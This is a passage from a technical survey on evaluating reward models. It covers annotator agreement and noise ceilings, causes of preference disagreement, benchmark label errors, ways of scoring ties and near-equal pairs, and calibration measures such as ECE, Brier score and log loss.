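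The research-report paper treats its 71.4% agreement rate as a practical upper bound and concludes that its model's remaining errors come mostly from ambiguous pairs. This looks too optimistic. The model's accuracy of 65.7% is 73% of the way from chance to 71.4%, but only 48% of the way to a ceiling of 82.7%. If the test labels are majorities of three experts, the ceiling could be 92.1%, which would put the model 37% of the way there. Agreement also varies by subject, with kappas from 0.348 for the arts to 0.503 for law and regulation, equivalent to agreement rates of about 67% and 75%.

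Zhu and colleagues don't report how often two designers agreed, but the rate works out to about 57.5% if two figures they do report cover the same votes. The first is that, on average, 74.1% of the five votes on a pair went to the winning side. The second is another ceiling, 76.7%, calculated by giving full credit for pairs that split 5–0 or 4–1 and half credit for 3–2 splits. Together they imply that 46.6% of the pairs split 3–2, about 36% split 4–1 and about 17% were unanimous. With this much disagreement, the ceiling for predicting one designer's choice is at most 69.4%, not the 74.1% that the paper uses. The paper's formula would give 68.8% even if all five designers chose by tossing coins. However, the network's target is the majority of five, for which the ceiling could be as high as 83%, so its accuracy of 61.1% may leave much more room for improvement than the comparison with 74.1%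 suggests.

In SocialArena, all three annotators gave the same label to 39.2% of the samples, and exactly two agreed on another 52.5%. A random pair of annotators therefore agrees on A = 39.2 + 52.5/3 = 56.7% of the samples. With k possible labels, the upper bound becomes (1 + √((k − 1)(kA − 1)))/k, which is 73.8% here, where k = 4. The paper describes its annotators as highly consistent because random guessing would produce full agreement only 6.25% of the time, but doing better than random guessing is weak evidence of high consistency.

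*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher agreement for its 40,476 pairs, with a weighted kappa of 0.890. Weighted kappa penalises large differences on a rating scale more than small ones. But the team calculated it after filtering the ratings. Three to five people rated each pair, and the team kept the three ratings that agreed most, then dropped the pair if those three were more than two points apart. This kind of selection can produce agreement even when the ratings are random. If five people each toss a coin, at least three of the coins always match, so the three that agree most are always unanimous. The effect is weaker on a six-point scale, but it is still present.

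HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset in the series, gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. Its weighted kappa is 0.389 with all ratings included and 0.878 in a filtered version, although the filtered version also asked annotators for direct preferences instead of separate ratings. The 0.890 measures how consistent the remaining labels are, not how often the original annotators agreed, so it doesn't establish a noise ceiling.

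Datasets with one vote per pair contain no information about agreement. In Chatbot Arena, the best-known example, visitors ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. A vote that everybody would share looks the same in the record as one made at random. A reward model's accuracy on fresh votes shows that the noise ceiling is at least that high, but not how much higher it is. Collecting more votes later would only partly solve the problem, because the new voters would be judging answers to somebody else's question.

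### What people disagree about

The most detailed study of the causes of disagreement is *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which released the individual annotations for two datasets previously published with only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs. Four annotators judge each pair, choosing an answer or a tie and marking any preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators rate each answer from 1 to 5. A one-point gap between an annotator's ratings of the two answers counts as a slight preference, and a larger gap as a significant one.

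A pair is "diverging" if annotators favour different answers and at least one of them has a significant preference. 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 are diverging. Annotators have significant preferences for opposite answers in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

The team read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories of causes. Three team members classified 50 new pairs from each dataset and agreed moderately well on the full set of causes (kappa 0.59 and 0.58). A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

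| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | The model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
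| Refusals | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False claims, broken output and other errors | 14% | 24% |

One HelpSteer2 prompt asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer introduces itself as a database and lists its strengths, while the other shows a command prompt and waits for input. Both are reasonable readings of the prompt. In a MultiPref example, the user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and one answer gives 356 words of advice while the other gives 53.

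Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences, not annotators' mistakes. The table supports this only in part. The samples are small, so a share of 20% could easily be off by eight points or more. The bigger problem is that the researchers inferred the causes from the answers and did not ask the annotators for their reasons. If an annotator clicks carelessly on a pair whose answers differ in length, the resulting disagreement will look like one about length. The table therefore shows that most contested pairs offer a sensible reason to disagree, but it doesn't show that the annotators disagreed for that reason.

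The paper's findings about reward models don't depend on the classification. The team trained several reward models on top of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. Ideally, a reward model would give contested pairs a smaller margin than pairs everyone agrees on. On HelpSteer2, a model trained to predict combined ratings gave agreed pairs an average margin of 1.57, contested pairs 1.22, and pairs that most annotators called ties 0.86. Pairs where annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions averaged 1.34, more than contested pairs in general. The paper describes the margins on contested and agreed pairs as similar. That slightly overstates the similarity for this model, since its margin on contested pairs is about halfway between its margins on ties and agreed pairs.

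But a stricter test also found that the models' margins don't identify the pairs that divide people. It measures how often a strongly contested pair gets a smaller margin than a pair that isn't strongly contested, so 50% means the margin carries no information. The Bradley–Terry models trained on majority labels scored 45.8% on MultiPref and 48.2% on HelpSteer2. Training on every individual vote didn't help (43.8% and 48.9%).

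The problem doesn't show up in accuracy scores. Measured against individual votes, the same models reach 66.3% and 68.3% when trained on majority labels, and 64.8% and 67.8% when trained on all votes. Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models that predict a mean and a variance for each answer, using the whole distribution of slight, significant and tied judgements. These models score 0.16 higher at identifying contested pairs, on a scale from 0 to 1, with about the same accuracy.

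Language models used as judges also pick a winner about as often when annotators disagree as when they agree. On MultiPref, a judge with a standard prompt picked a winner in 73.1% of agreed pairs and 73.8% of contested ones. When annotators disagreed about whether the model should comply or refuse, the judge chose the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. A model trained to refuse in such cases will therefore score lower, even though many people would want it to refuse.

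### Estimates of the noise rate

Other researchers treat contradictory labels as noise to clean up. Pan and colleagues (2026), for example, used Cleanlab, which flags labels that a trained classifier confidently contradicts. In the five datasets they tested, it flagged 47.8% of labels in SHP, 39.0% in HH-RLHF, 6.1% in UltraFeedback (whose annotator was a language model), 3.6% in the original HelpSteer and 1.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF.

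HH-RLHF's annotators are unlikely to have been ten times as careless as HelpSteer's, and part of the gap may come from the format of the data. Pan and colleagues treat reward modelling as predicting a score for each answer separately. HelpSteer's annotators did score answers that way, but in HH-RLHF an answer is "chosen" only relative to its partner, so a mediocre answer can be chosen or rejected depending on what it is paired with. For a classifier that processes one answer at a time, such data would contain many contradictory labels even if every annotator had been perfect.

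Wang, Zheng and colleagues had tried a different method on HH-RLHF two years earlier. They trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different random orders and called the average margin for each pair its preference strength. This was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected answer higher even though they had trained on the opposite label. Many other pairs had a strength close to zero. In one of these, a user asks for help with a running routine, and the two answers are "What kind of running are you interested in?" and "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?"

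To check the method, the team had GPT-4 relabel the validation set and compared its labels with the originals in groups of 500 pairs. GPT-4 matched 95.6% of the original labels in the group with the highest preference strength, 54.4% in the group with strength near zero, and 16.4% in the group with the lowest. New reward models trained only on the weakest fifth of the data did worse than random guessing on the validation set, and flipping those labels made them useful.

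The paper calls the negative pairs incorrect, but these results are equally consistent with those pairs reflecting a minority taste. If 70% of annotators like detailed answers and 30% like short ones, ten models trained on everyone's votes will all learn to score detailed answers higher, and the votes for short answers will have negative preference strength. GPT-4 would probably agree with the majority too. Flipping the minority's votes would then raise accuracy on the validation set by making the training data more uniform, without correcting any mistakes. Cleanlab also can't distinguish a minority taste from a labelling error.

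### Error or taste

Suppose three out of five annotators prefer the first answer. If one answer is better and annotators sometimes make mistakes, the 3–2 vote is weak evidence that the first is better. More votes would show which one is, and the majority label is more reliable than any single vote. If annotators instead differ in taste or read the prompt differently, all five may have labelled the pair correctly. More votes would then only confirm that the population is divided, and the majority label would not distinguish this pair from one with a 5–0 vote.

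A reward model learns different margins from individual votes than from majority labels. When it trains on individual votes, the Bradley–Terry loss for a pair is lowest at a margin of ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of votes for the first answer. This margin is 0.41 for a 3–2 split and 1.39 for a 4–1 split. When it trains only on the majority label, a larger margin always lowers the loss, however close the vote was. Zhang and colleagues' models show some of this effect. On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed, the average predicted probability for the preferred answer was 79% after training on majority labels and 67% after training on all votes.

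Accuracy is less sensitive, because it depends only on which answer wins. Random mistakes in the training labels pull p towards one half but don't push it past one half unless more than half the labels are wrong. Shen and colleagues tested this by flipping 30% of the training labels in four datasets. Most of their reward models kept over 90% of their peak accuracy. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF did worst, keeping 78.9%. If its peak was 70%, for example, it fell to about 55%, close to the 50% that random guessing would get. Differences in taste don't average out like this, because a reward model trained on pooled votes learns the majority's preference and is wrong for the minority whenever the two groups disagree.

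The direct way to separate the two explanations is to ask the same person twice. Let W be the rate at which people repeat their own choice, and A the rate at which two different people agree on the same pairs. If a person's two choices are independent apart from their stable preference, the total disagreement splits neatly:

1 − A = (1 − W) + (W − A)

The term 1 − W is how often each person contradicts themselves, and W − A is the part of the disagreement due to lasting differences between people. If two people disagree on 40% of pairs and each contradicts themselves on 32%, lasting differences account for 8 of the 40 points.

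In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared answers that drew on stored information about a user, and ten of them returned three days later to judge the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Slight preferences were so unstable that the paper tests reward models only on pairs where someone had called one answer "much better".

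Applying the ceiling formula to W suggests that even a perfect model of each participant's tastes would match only 68–80% of the choices from one session. With 75 comparisons, however, the standard error is more than five points, and participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the changes may not have been reversals. The test also doesn't include a reported A for the same pairs, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement between people is lasting. We can't substitute A from another dataset, because the difficulty of the pairs may differ. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other more often than these participants agreed with themselves, presumably because their pairs were easier. Still, an inconsistency rate as high as 32% makes it hard to believe that nearly all disagreement comes from firm personal preferences.

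### When correctness decides the label

Many benchmark pairs, such as a correct proof and a wrong one, have labels that don't depend on taste, so the limit on accuracy comes from labelling errors. *RewardBench* manually checked its pairs against a minimum standard of correctness and preferred a smaller benchmark to a contradictory one. Its guidelines also settled some matters of taste by rule. A refusal could never be the chosen answer in a test of capabilities, but it was the expected choice in a test of safety.

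In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) had three senior PhD students in language processing each label 50 of the RewardBench tasks that their ten best reward models most often got wrong. The majority agreed with the benchmark on 49 of the 50 tasks. This is reassuring because wrong labels should be most common among the tasks that good models fail. But with only 50 tasks, the error rate in this group could still be 10%.

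A much larger audit is less favourable. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 benchmark items and looked for items that stronger models "fail" more often than weaker ones. They model the probability of matching the label as

P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the model's general ability, b the item's difficulty and a the steepness of the curve. A very weak model matches the label with probability c and a very strong one with probability d. For each item, they fit the curve once with d = 1 and once with d = 0, and flag the item if d = 0 fits better. The shares below are of all items in each benchmark.

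| Benchmark | Items | Flagged | Share | Highest share in a subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,652 | 86 | 3.2% | Chat and Chat-Hard, 9% each |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,385 | 139 | 10.0% | Precise Instruction Following, 21% |
| RM-Bench | 10,324 | 596 | 5.8% | Chat at the Hard level, 31% |
| JudgeBench | 249 | 21 | 8.4% | Knowledge, 14% |

Across all the benchmarks in the study, GPT-5.4 judged 81% of flagged items to be mislabelled or to have no single best answer, compared with 3% of the rest, so a flag doesn't prove an error. GPT-5.4 weighed the opinions of several strong models, so a mistake that strong models share would count against the label. The two audits don't really conflict, since RewardBench has the lowest share of the four benchmarks and the human audit was too small to rule out a rate of 9% in the hardest chat pairs.

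Most of the label errors come from mechanical rules. In Precise Instruction Following, a program can mark an answer as correct because it literally obeys a constraint, even when a rejected answer serves the user better. In RM-Bench's Hard chat pairs, the chosen answer was forced to be short, while the rejected one is detailed but contains a planted error. That error may matter less than the missing detail, so some of the low scores on that level may reflect reasonable choices by the reward models. In mathematics, where the label depends on the final answer, the share of label errors is only 1–3% at every level. Other errors were already in the datasets that supplied the benchmarks' questions.

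Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the highest scorers on these benchmarks, matches 78% of the labels flagged as doubtful on preference tasks, while its peers match 38%. At those rates, the difference would amount to about four points on RewardBench 2. Land and Bikel suggest that the model's training data may have included benchmark pairs, or that its developers may have tuned it too closely to public benchmarks. It might also have learned the same rules of thumb that produced the labels. Skywork hasn't released the training data, so outsiders can't check for overlap.

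## How should ties and near-equal pairs be scored?

Annotators often answer "about the same" when given the option, and pairwise accuracy has no obvious way to count that answer. A benchmark's rule for scoring these pairs can change a reward model's score by ten points or more, and can change which of two models scores higher.

### Ties, splits and small margins

A human tie is an annotator's judgement that two answers are about equally good. In an even split, annotators have clear preferences, but half favour one answer and half favour the other. A near-zero margin means the reward model has given both answers almost the same score.

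If all annotators call a pair a tie, a chatbot can give either answer without disappointing anyone, but if half strongly prefer one answer and half strongly prefer the other, either choice disappoints half the users. The Bradley–Terry model can't distinguish these cases, because both have a 50% chance of winning and therefore a margin of zero. A margin near zero can also mean that the reward model can't distinguish a good answer from a bad one.

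These cases are easy to confuse. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, argue that ties are common in HH-RLHF, citing the many pairs to which Wang, Zheng and colleagues' ten reward models gave an average margin near zero. One of their examples asks about the themes of *Oliver Twist*. The chosen answer lists several themes, while the rejected one says that the book is about being poor and then digresses into raising children. The average margin is 0.0, but many readers would prefer one of the answers. The small margin may only mean that the reward models were poor at judging answers about literature.

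### One example, several scores

Suppose annotators judge 100 pairs and call 20 of them ties. A reward model that never gives equal scores orders 56 of the other 80 correctly.

If the benchmark drops the ties, the accuracy is 56/80 = 70%. If each tie earns half credit, it is (56 + 10)/100 = 66%. Half credit is the usual convention for draws in sport, and *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) uses it for football, baseball and tennis results. If a share t of the pairs are ties and a model's accuracy on the rest is a, its half-credit score is (1 − t)a + t/2. Half credit therefore multiplies the gap between any two models by 1 − t, so the ranking is the same as when the ties are dropped.

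A benchmark can also force annotators to choose. If they choose at random when they see no difference, the expected score is again 66%, but the random labels raise the score's standard error from 4.1 to 4.7 points.

Unlike these rules, three-way scoring checks whether the reward model identifies ties. It allows three predictions, "first better", "second better" and "tie", and gives credit only for the right one. Since the reward model almost never produces exact ties, the evaluator has to set a threshold and count any smaller margin as a predicted tie. The next table uses invented margins for the same 100 pairs.

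| Threshold | Human ties recognised | Correct orderings left | Wrong orderings left | Three-way accuracy | Accuracy if all ties are dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 56 | 24 | 56% | 70% |
| 0.2 | 8 | 52 | 19 | 60% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 14 | 44 | 12 | 58% | 79% |
| 1 | 18 | 28 | 5 | 46% | 85% |
| No limit | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20% | undefined |

Raising the threshold to 0.2 gains eight recognised ties and loses four correct orderings. Raising it further to 0.5 gains six more ties but loses eight more correct orderings. Wrong orderings that become predicted ties don't change the score, since they get no credit either way.

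Three-way scoring can reverse a ranking. A second model that orders 54 of the 80 pairs correctly would score 67.5% without ties, below the first model's 70%. But if applying some threshold meant that it labelled 14 ties correctly but lost four correct orderings, its three-way accuracy would be 64%, above the first model's best of 60%.

### Tuning the threshold, and gaming it

Most of the work on this problem comes from machine translation, where researchers check automatic metrics (programs that score translations) against human scores. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) proposed three-way accuracy for this purpose. In its English–German data, expert translators counted errors and weighted them by severity, which left 53% of pairs tied. In about three quarters of those ties, neither translation had any errors.

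Their smallest example shows how dropping ties can hide a metric's errors. Six translations have human scores 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2, so 6 of the 15 possible pairs are ties. One metric gives them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, and gets 14 of the 15 pairs right. Another gives them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and gets only 9 right because it gives the four equal translations different scores. Without the ties, the second metric gets all 9 remaining pairs right and the first gets 8.

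To compare metrics that produce ties with metrics that don't, Deutsch and colleagues search for the threshold that gives each metric its highest three-way accuracy. They call this tie calibration. The candidates are all the differences in score that occur in the data. Older rules gave very different rankings of the 18 entries, one of which was a dummy metric that ties every pair:

| Metric | Pairs it ties | Rank with Kendall's τ_b | Rank if its ties count as errors | Rank with tie calibration |
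|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric-X | 0.7% | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| MaTESe | 71.9% | 2 | 16 | 4 |
| GEMBA-GPT-4 | 69.6% | 1 | 15 | 6 |

A metric could improve its τ_b result by giving every translation of a hard sentence the same score. This version of Kendall's tau is undefined when all the scores for a sentence are tied, and the organisers of the annual metrics competition left such sentences out of the average. Deutsch and colleagues demonstrated the loophole by rounding Metric-X's scores into a few equal-width buckets, which greatly raised its correlation while reducing the number of sentences that counted. MaTESe had benefited in the same way, though presumably not by design. Its correlation of 0.281 came from 773 sentences. Metric-X's correlation was 0.270 on 1,133 sentences, but 0.296 on the same 773.

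Counting a metric's ties as errors has the opposite fault of penalizing ties too heavily. MaTESe's correlation under that rule was −0.459, and breaking its ties at random would have raised it to about 0.15.

Reward-model benchmarks have the same weakness if they drop the pairs on which a judge declares a tie. In the last column of the first table, accuracy rises from 70% to 85% only because the model abstains on more of its doubtful pairs. Giving half credit for the model's ties removes most of the incentive to abstain. At a threshold of 0.5, the model would get 44 correct orderings and 24 half credits on the 80 pairs, for an accuracy of 70% again. Malik and colleagues apply the same principle in RewardBench 2 to language models that rate each answer from 1 to 10. The judge gets 0.5 if the correct answer shares the top rating with one other answer, 0.33 if it shares it with two, and 0.25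 if it shares it with all three.

Three-way scoring has a different baseline problem. On English–German, the dummy metric that ties every pair has a three-way accuracy of 53.4%, and the best real metric reaches only 60.5%. That 60.5% is better compared with 53.4% than with a 50% chance level. Deutsch and colleagues suggest reporting precision and recall separately for ties and for correct orderings. By these measures, COMET-22, another metric, did much better on ties than on orderings at almost every threshold.

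Tuning the threshold on the test labels can also inflate accuracy. Deutsch and colleagues defend it as the fairest way to compare metrics with different scales, and a single threshold can't overfit much on 120,000 pairs. On a few hundred preference pairs, it could add a point or two to accuracy, so a benchmark of that size should tune on separate data. But thresholds don't always transfer between datasets. For BLEURT-20, a third metric, swapping thresholds between the 2021 and 2022 English–German data changed accuracy by about 2% in relative terms. The Chinese–English thresholds did not transfer, probably because 23% of pairs were ties in 2021 and 41% in 2022.

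A single threshold also assumes that a given score difference means the same thing for every kind of prompt. Three-way accuracy changes if a reward model spreads its scores widely on mathematics and narrowly on poetry, although ordinary pairwise accuracy doesn't. The resulting ties don't form a consistent ranking either. With a threshold of 0.5 and scores of 0, 0.4 and 0.8, the second answer ties with both others, yet the third beats the first.

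Yamasaki's model avoids a hand-picked threshold by learning the curve that turns the margin between two ratings into a win probability. The only requirement is that the curve never slopes downwards. Where the data can't support a strict order, the curve may be flat at 50%, so two items with different ratings can still tie exactly. Such a tie means that the evidence is too weak to rank the two items, not that people consider them equal.

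Soft pairwise accuracy uses no threshold. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) introduced it for comparing translation systems. For each pair, the measure calculates one p-value from the human scores and one from the metric's scores, both testing whether the first system is better, and scores the pair as 1 minus the difference between them. If the p-values are 0.4 and 0.1, the pair scores 0.7, whereas ordinary accuracy would give it full credit because both favour the first system. Soft pairwise accuracy was more stable than pairwise accuracy when the researchers removed systems or annotations, and it produced more statistically significant differences between metrics.

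It doesn't solve the problem of tied answers. Exact ties between systems hardly ever occur because each system's score averages over many translations, and the paper leaves ties between single translations to Deutsch and colleagues. A similar score for preference pairs could compare the reward model's predicted probability that an answer is preferred with the share of votes for the same answer. This would reward a prediction near 50% on a close call if each pair had several votes. If each pair had only one vote, a prediction of 0% or 100% would have the highest expected score, however divided people are.

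### Adding ties to Bradley–Terry

Statisticians extended the Bradley–Terry model to ties more than fifty years ago. Let d = r₁ − r₂ be the margin. Rao and Kupper (1967) assumed that people notice a difference only if it exceeds a threshold α:

P(first wins) = σ(d − α)

P(second wins) = σ(−d − α)

P(tie) = 1 − P(first wins) − P(second wins)

Davidson (1970) instead made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities:

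P(first wins) = e^(d/2) / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + 2ν)

P(tie) = 2ν / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + 2ν)

Both reduce to Bradley–Terry when α = 0 or ν = 0. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, assume that equally good answers tie half the time, which requires α = ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and ν = 1. Those settings give the following probabilities:

| Margin | Rao–Kupper: first wins / tie / second wins | Davidson: first wins / tie / second wins |
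|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% / 50% / 25% | 25% / 50% / 25% |
| 1 | 48% / 42% / 11% | 39% / 47% / 14% |
| 2 | 71% / 25% / 4% | 53% / 39% / 7% |
| 3 | 87% / 11% / 2% | 67% / 30% / 3% |

Davidson's model and the Rao–Kupper model imply different effects when developers discard ties. In Davidson's model, a true margin of d gives odds of e^d for a win against a loss, exactly as in Bradley–Terry, so a reward model trained only on the decided pairs learns the right margins. In the Rao–Kupper model, a true margin of 1 gives odds of 4.35 to 1 among decided pairs, so a reward model trained on them with Bradley–Terry would learn a margin of 1.47.

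Forcing annotators to choose has the opposite effect. Liu, Ge and Zhu assume that the Rao–Kupper model is true and that annotators break ties at random. They prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model then learns the margin

d + ln[(2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−d)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−d))], where θ = e^α

With θ = 3, a true margin of 1 becomes 0.77. The error always moves the margin towards zero and is at most ln[(1 + θ²)/(2θ)], which is 0.51 for θ = 3. Under Davidson's model with ν = 1, random tie-breaking halves every margin.

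The learned margin always has the same sign as the true one, so these distortions don't change which answer scores higher, and pairwise accuracy can't detect them. They matter to anyone who uses the margins as probabilities or training rewards.

### What happens when models train on ties

Chen, Yang and colleagues tested ties in direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. For translation, they sampled 32 versions of each sentence and ranked them with BLEURT. They paired the best version with the worst as a clear preference, and the two non-identical versions with the closest scores as a tie, counting the slightly better one as the winner. For summarisation, they used a trained model to find the pair with the smallest margin for each prompt, and treated these pairs, about 15% of the data, as ties.

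Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO worsened results at nearly every distance from the starting model, and the best systems were all trained on clear pairs alone. Adding ties also kept the trained model closer to the starting model, which the mathematics of DPO may explain. If both answers have a 50% chance of winning, the ideal model keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the starting model. Labelling the pairs as ties and replacing Bradley–Terry with the Rao–Kupper or Davidson model avoided the loss of quality and still kept the trained model closer to the starting model.

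This supports the usual practice of discarding close pairs when the training method can't handle ties. Llama 3's developers discarded them for DPO, and Qwen2's developers built pairs from the answers that a reward model scored highest and lowest. But the experiment tested pairs that an automatic score can't separate, and no human called any of them a tie.

There is less evidence from reward models themselves. Liu, Ge and Zhu report that fine-tuning with the Rao–Kupper model clearly beat Bradley–Terry on data with ties, but open language models had supplied the tie labels. They name the lack of human-labelled ties as the paper's main limitation. In *Reward Lightning*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) use a Bradley–Terry loss with ties for a reward model that scores generated video. They describe this loss as generally effective, but it kept widening the margins on easy pairs.

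A simpler option keeps the Bradley–Terry loss and gives each tie a target of 50%. *RENEW* (2026) compares this with dropping ties in models that learn to predict what happens next in puzzle games. In Sokoban, including ties reduced the baseline method's error from 0.115 to 0.086 but raised the error of the paper's own method from 0.078 to 0.085. Most of the differences were within the confidence intervals over five runs. These ties were exact because a program compared both predictions with the truth, so the result is weak evidence about how to treat ties from people who can't decide between two essays.

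### Questions with several right answers

The Ties subset of RewardBench 2, whose questions have many right answers, approaches the problem without asking anyone to declare a tie. If L and H are the lowest and highest scores among the correct answers, and W is the highest score among the wrong ones, its two checks are

L > W and L − W > H − L

Suppose a reward model scores "red" 4.0, "green" 3.5 and "blue" 3.2 as colours of the rainbow, and "brown" 1.0. The gap between right and wrong is 2.2 and the spread among the right answers is 0.8, so the model passes both checks. Another model scores the same answers 6.0, 3.0, 1.5 and 1.0. Its pairwise accuracy is also 100%, but it fails the second check because its gap is 0.5 and its spread is 4.5. Training a chatbot on those scores would push it much harder towards saying "red" than towards being right. Malik and colleagues included the second check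 because they want the signal for correctness to outweigh any signal that makes correct answers less varied.

The check needs no threshold because it compares two gaps on the same scale, so multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't change the result. A model can't pass by scoring everything equally, because it would fail the first check.

Ties scores differ a good deal from overall scores. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B leads the paper's overall table but scores 81.2 on Ties, behind LMUnit-llama3.1-70b, a language-model judge, at 90.6. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 67.2. Training data can affect Ties scores a lot. Among the reward models that the team built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, the best one trained on one preference dataset scored 62.4 on Ties, the best trained on another scored 56.0, and the best trained on both scored 87.6. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, combining the datasets brought a much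 smaller gain, from 71.1 to 76.4.

The Ties subset correlated less with best-of-n results than most other parts of RewardBench 2. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the choice of tasks, none of which directly needs the skill that Ties tests. Best-of-n sampling is also a poor test of that skill, because if a correct answer ranks first, the spread of scores among the other correct answers doesn't affect the result. The spread should matter more in reinforcement learning, where the sizes of the rewards influence training. The Ties questions are also short and factual, so a good score on them doesn't guarantee sensible margins between, for example, two equally good letters of condolence.

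### Removing ambiguous pairs

Most benchmarks avoid these problems by removing doubtful pairs in advance. In RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues required two language models to agree on the label of each Factuality item, which removed about 30% of the items. For Safety, they left out whole categories where people might reasonably want different behaviour, including subjective matters and underspecified requests.

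Comparing two reward models takes fewer pairs when the pairs are clear. If one model orders a pair correctly and the other reverses it, the first scores |2p − 1| of a point more on average, where p is the share of annotators who prefer one of the responses. That lead is 0.24 for a reward difference of 0.5 and 0.91 for a difference of 3. The number of pairs needed to detect a given difference in ordering ability grows with the inverse square of the lead, so it takes about 14 times as many pairs at a reward difference of 0.5 as at 3. Clear pairs lose this advantage if both models order all of them correctly.

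Filtering can hide mistakes on close calls, depending on how it is done. In the earlier worked example, equal numbers of pairs had reward differences of 0.5, 1, 2 and 3, and the reward model reversed every pair with a difference of 0.5.

| Test pairs | Noise ceiling | This model's accuracy | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, one vote each | 79.7% | 73.5% | 6 points |
| Only pairs where two votes agree | 91.8% | 83.2% | 9 points |
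| All pairs except the closest quarter, one vote each | 85.5% | 85.5% | none |

Keeping only pairs on which two annotators agree makes the fault easier to see, because some of the closest pairs remain and their labels are more reliable than single votes. Removing every close pair makes the faulty model look perfect. Benchmarks that keep only strong preferences, or that pair an excellent answer with a deliberately damaged one, are closer to removing every close pair.

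Near-equal pairs are common in RLHF because one policy's answers to a prompt tend to be more alike than answers from a strong and a weak chatbot. Easy pairs can harm training. Cheng and colleagues found that when their reward model learned from pairs of real and generated videos, it picked up superficial signs of which was which and became less sensitive to small differences in quality. They therefore capped the margin that such pairs could contribute at the average margin on the harder pairs.

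A benchmark can report clear and close pairs separately, which keeps the advantages of clear pairs without discarding the close ones. Each clear pair then needs only one label, leaving the rest of the annotation budget for several votes on each close pair, with "about the same" as an option. Those votes would also show whether annotators have no preference between the two responses or disagree about which is better.

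## What is lost by ignoring how confident the reward model is?

The margin between a reward model's scores for two answers implies a probability that people will prefer one of them, but pairwise accuracy only measures whether that probability is on the correct side of 50%. Two models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how well their probabilities match people's choices. This difference matters when developers combine reward models, choose which pairs to send to human annotators, or steer training away from uncertain rewards. It doesn't matter when a single reward model picks the best of n answers.

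### Probabilities and calibration

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward margin of 0.85 is a prediction that 70% of people will prefer the first answer. A calibrated reward model's predictions match how often people choose the first answer. If people choose it in only 60% of the pairs where the reward model predicts 70%, the reward model is overconfident.

Three measures take confidence into account. In all of them, q is the predicted probability that the first answer wins, and y is 1 if the annotator chose it and 0 otherwise.

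- Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the predictions into bins, such as 60–70% and 70–80%. It is the average gap between the mean prediction in a bin and the share of pairs in which people chose the first answer, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin.
- The Brier score is the average of (q − y)².
- Log loss is the average of −ln(probability given to the answer that the annotator chose). This is also the loss that Bradley–Terry training minimises.

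Lower is better for all three. Suppose that people split 60 to 40 on every pair in a large dataset, and four models make the following predictions:

| Probability given to the majority's answer | Margin | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 60% | 0.39 | 0.39 | 1.85 |
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 40% | −0.41 | 40% | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.75 |

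The models that predict 60% and 99% have the same accuracy, which is also the noise ceiling. But the 99% model has nearly three times the log loss, because 40% of the votes go to an answer it gave a 1% chance. By both the Brier score and log loss, it is worse than the model that always predicts 50%, and worse than the one that mildly favours the wrong answer on every pair. These scores therefore can't replace accuracy if only which answer wins matters.

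ECE can't replace accuracy either, since the model that always predicts 50% has a perfect ECE but is useless. The Brier score does penalise it. If each pair counts once in each order, then

Brier score = ¼ + average (q − f)² − average (f − ½)²

where f is the observed frequency among pairs that get the prediction q. The middle term measures miscalibration, and the last one measures how well the predictions separate pairs that the first answer usually wins from pairs that it usually loses. The 50% model has zero for both terms. The 60% and 99% models both gain 0.01 from the last term, but the 99% model loses 0.15 to miscalibration.

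### Measuring it with one vote per pair

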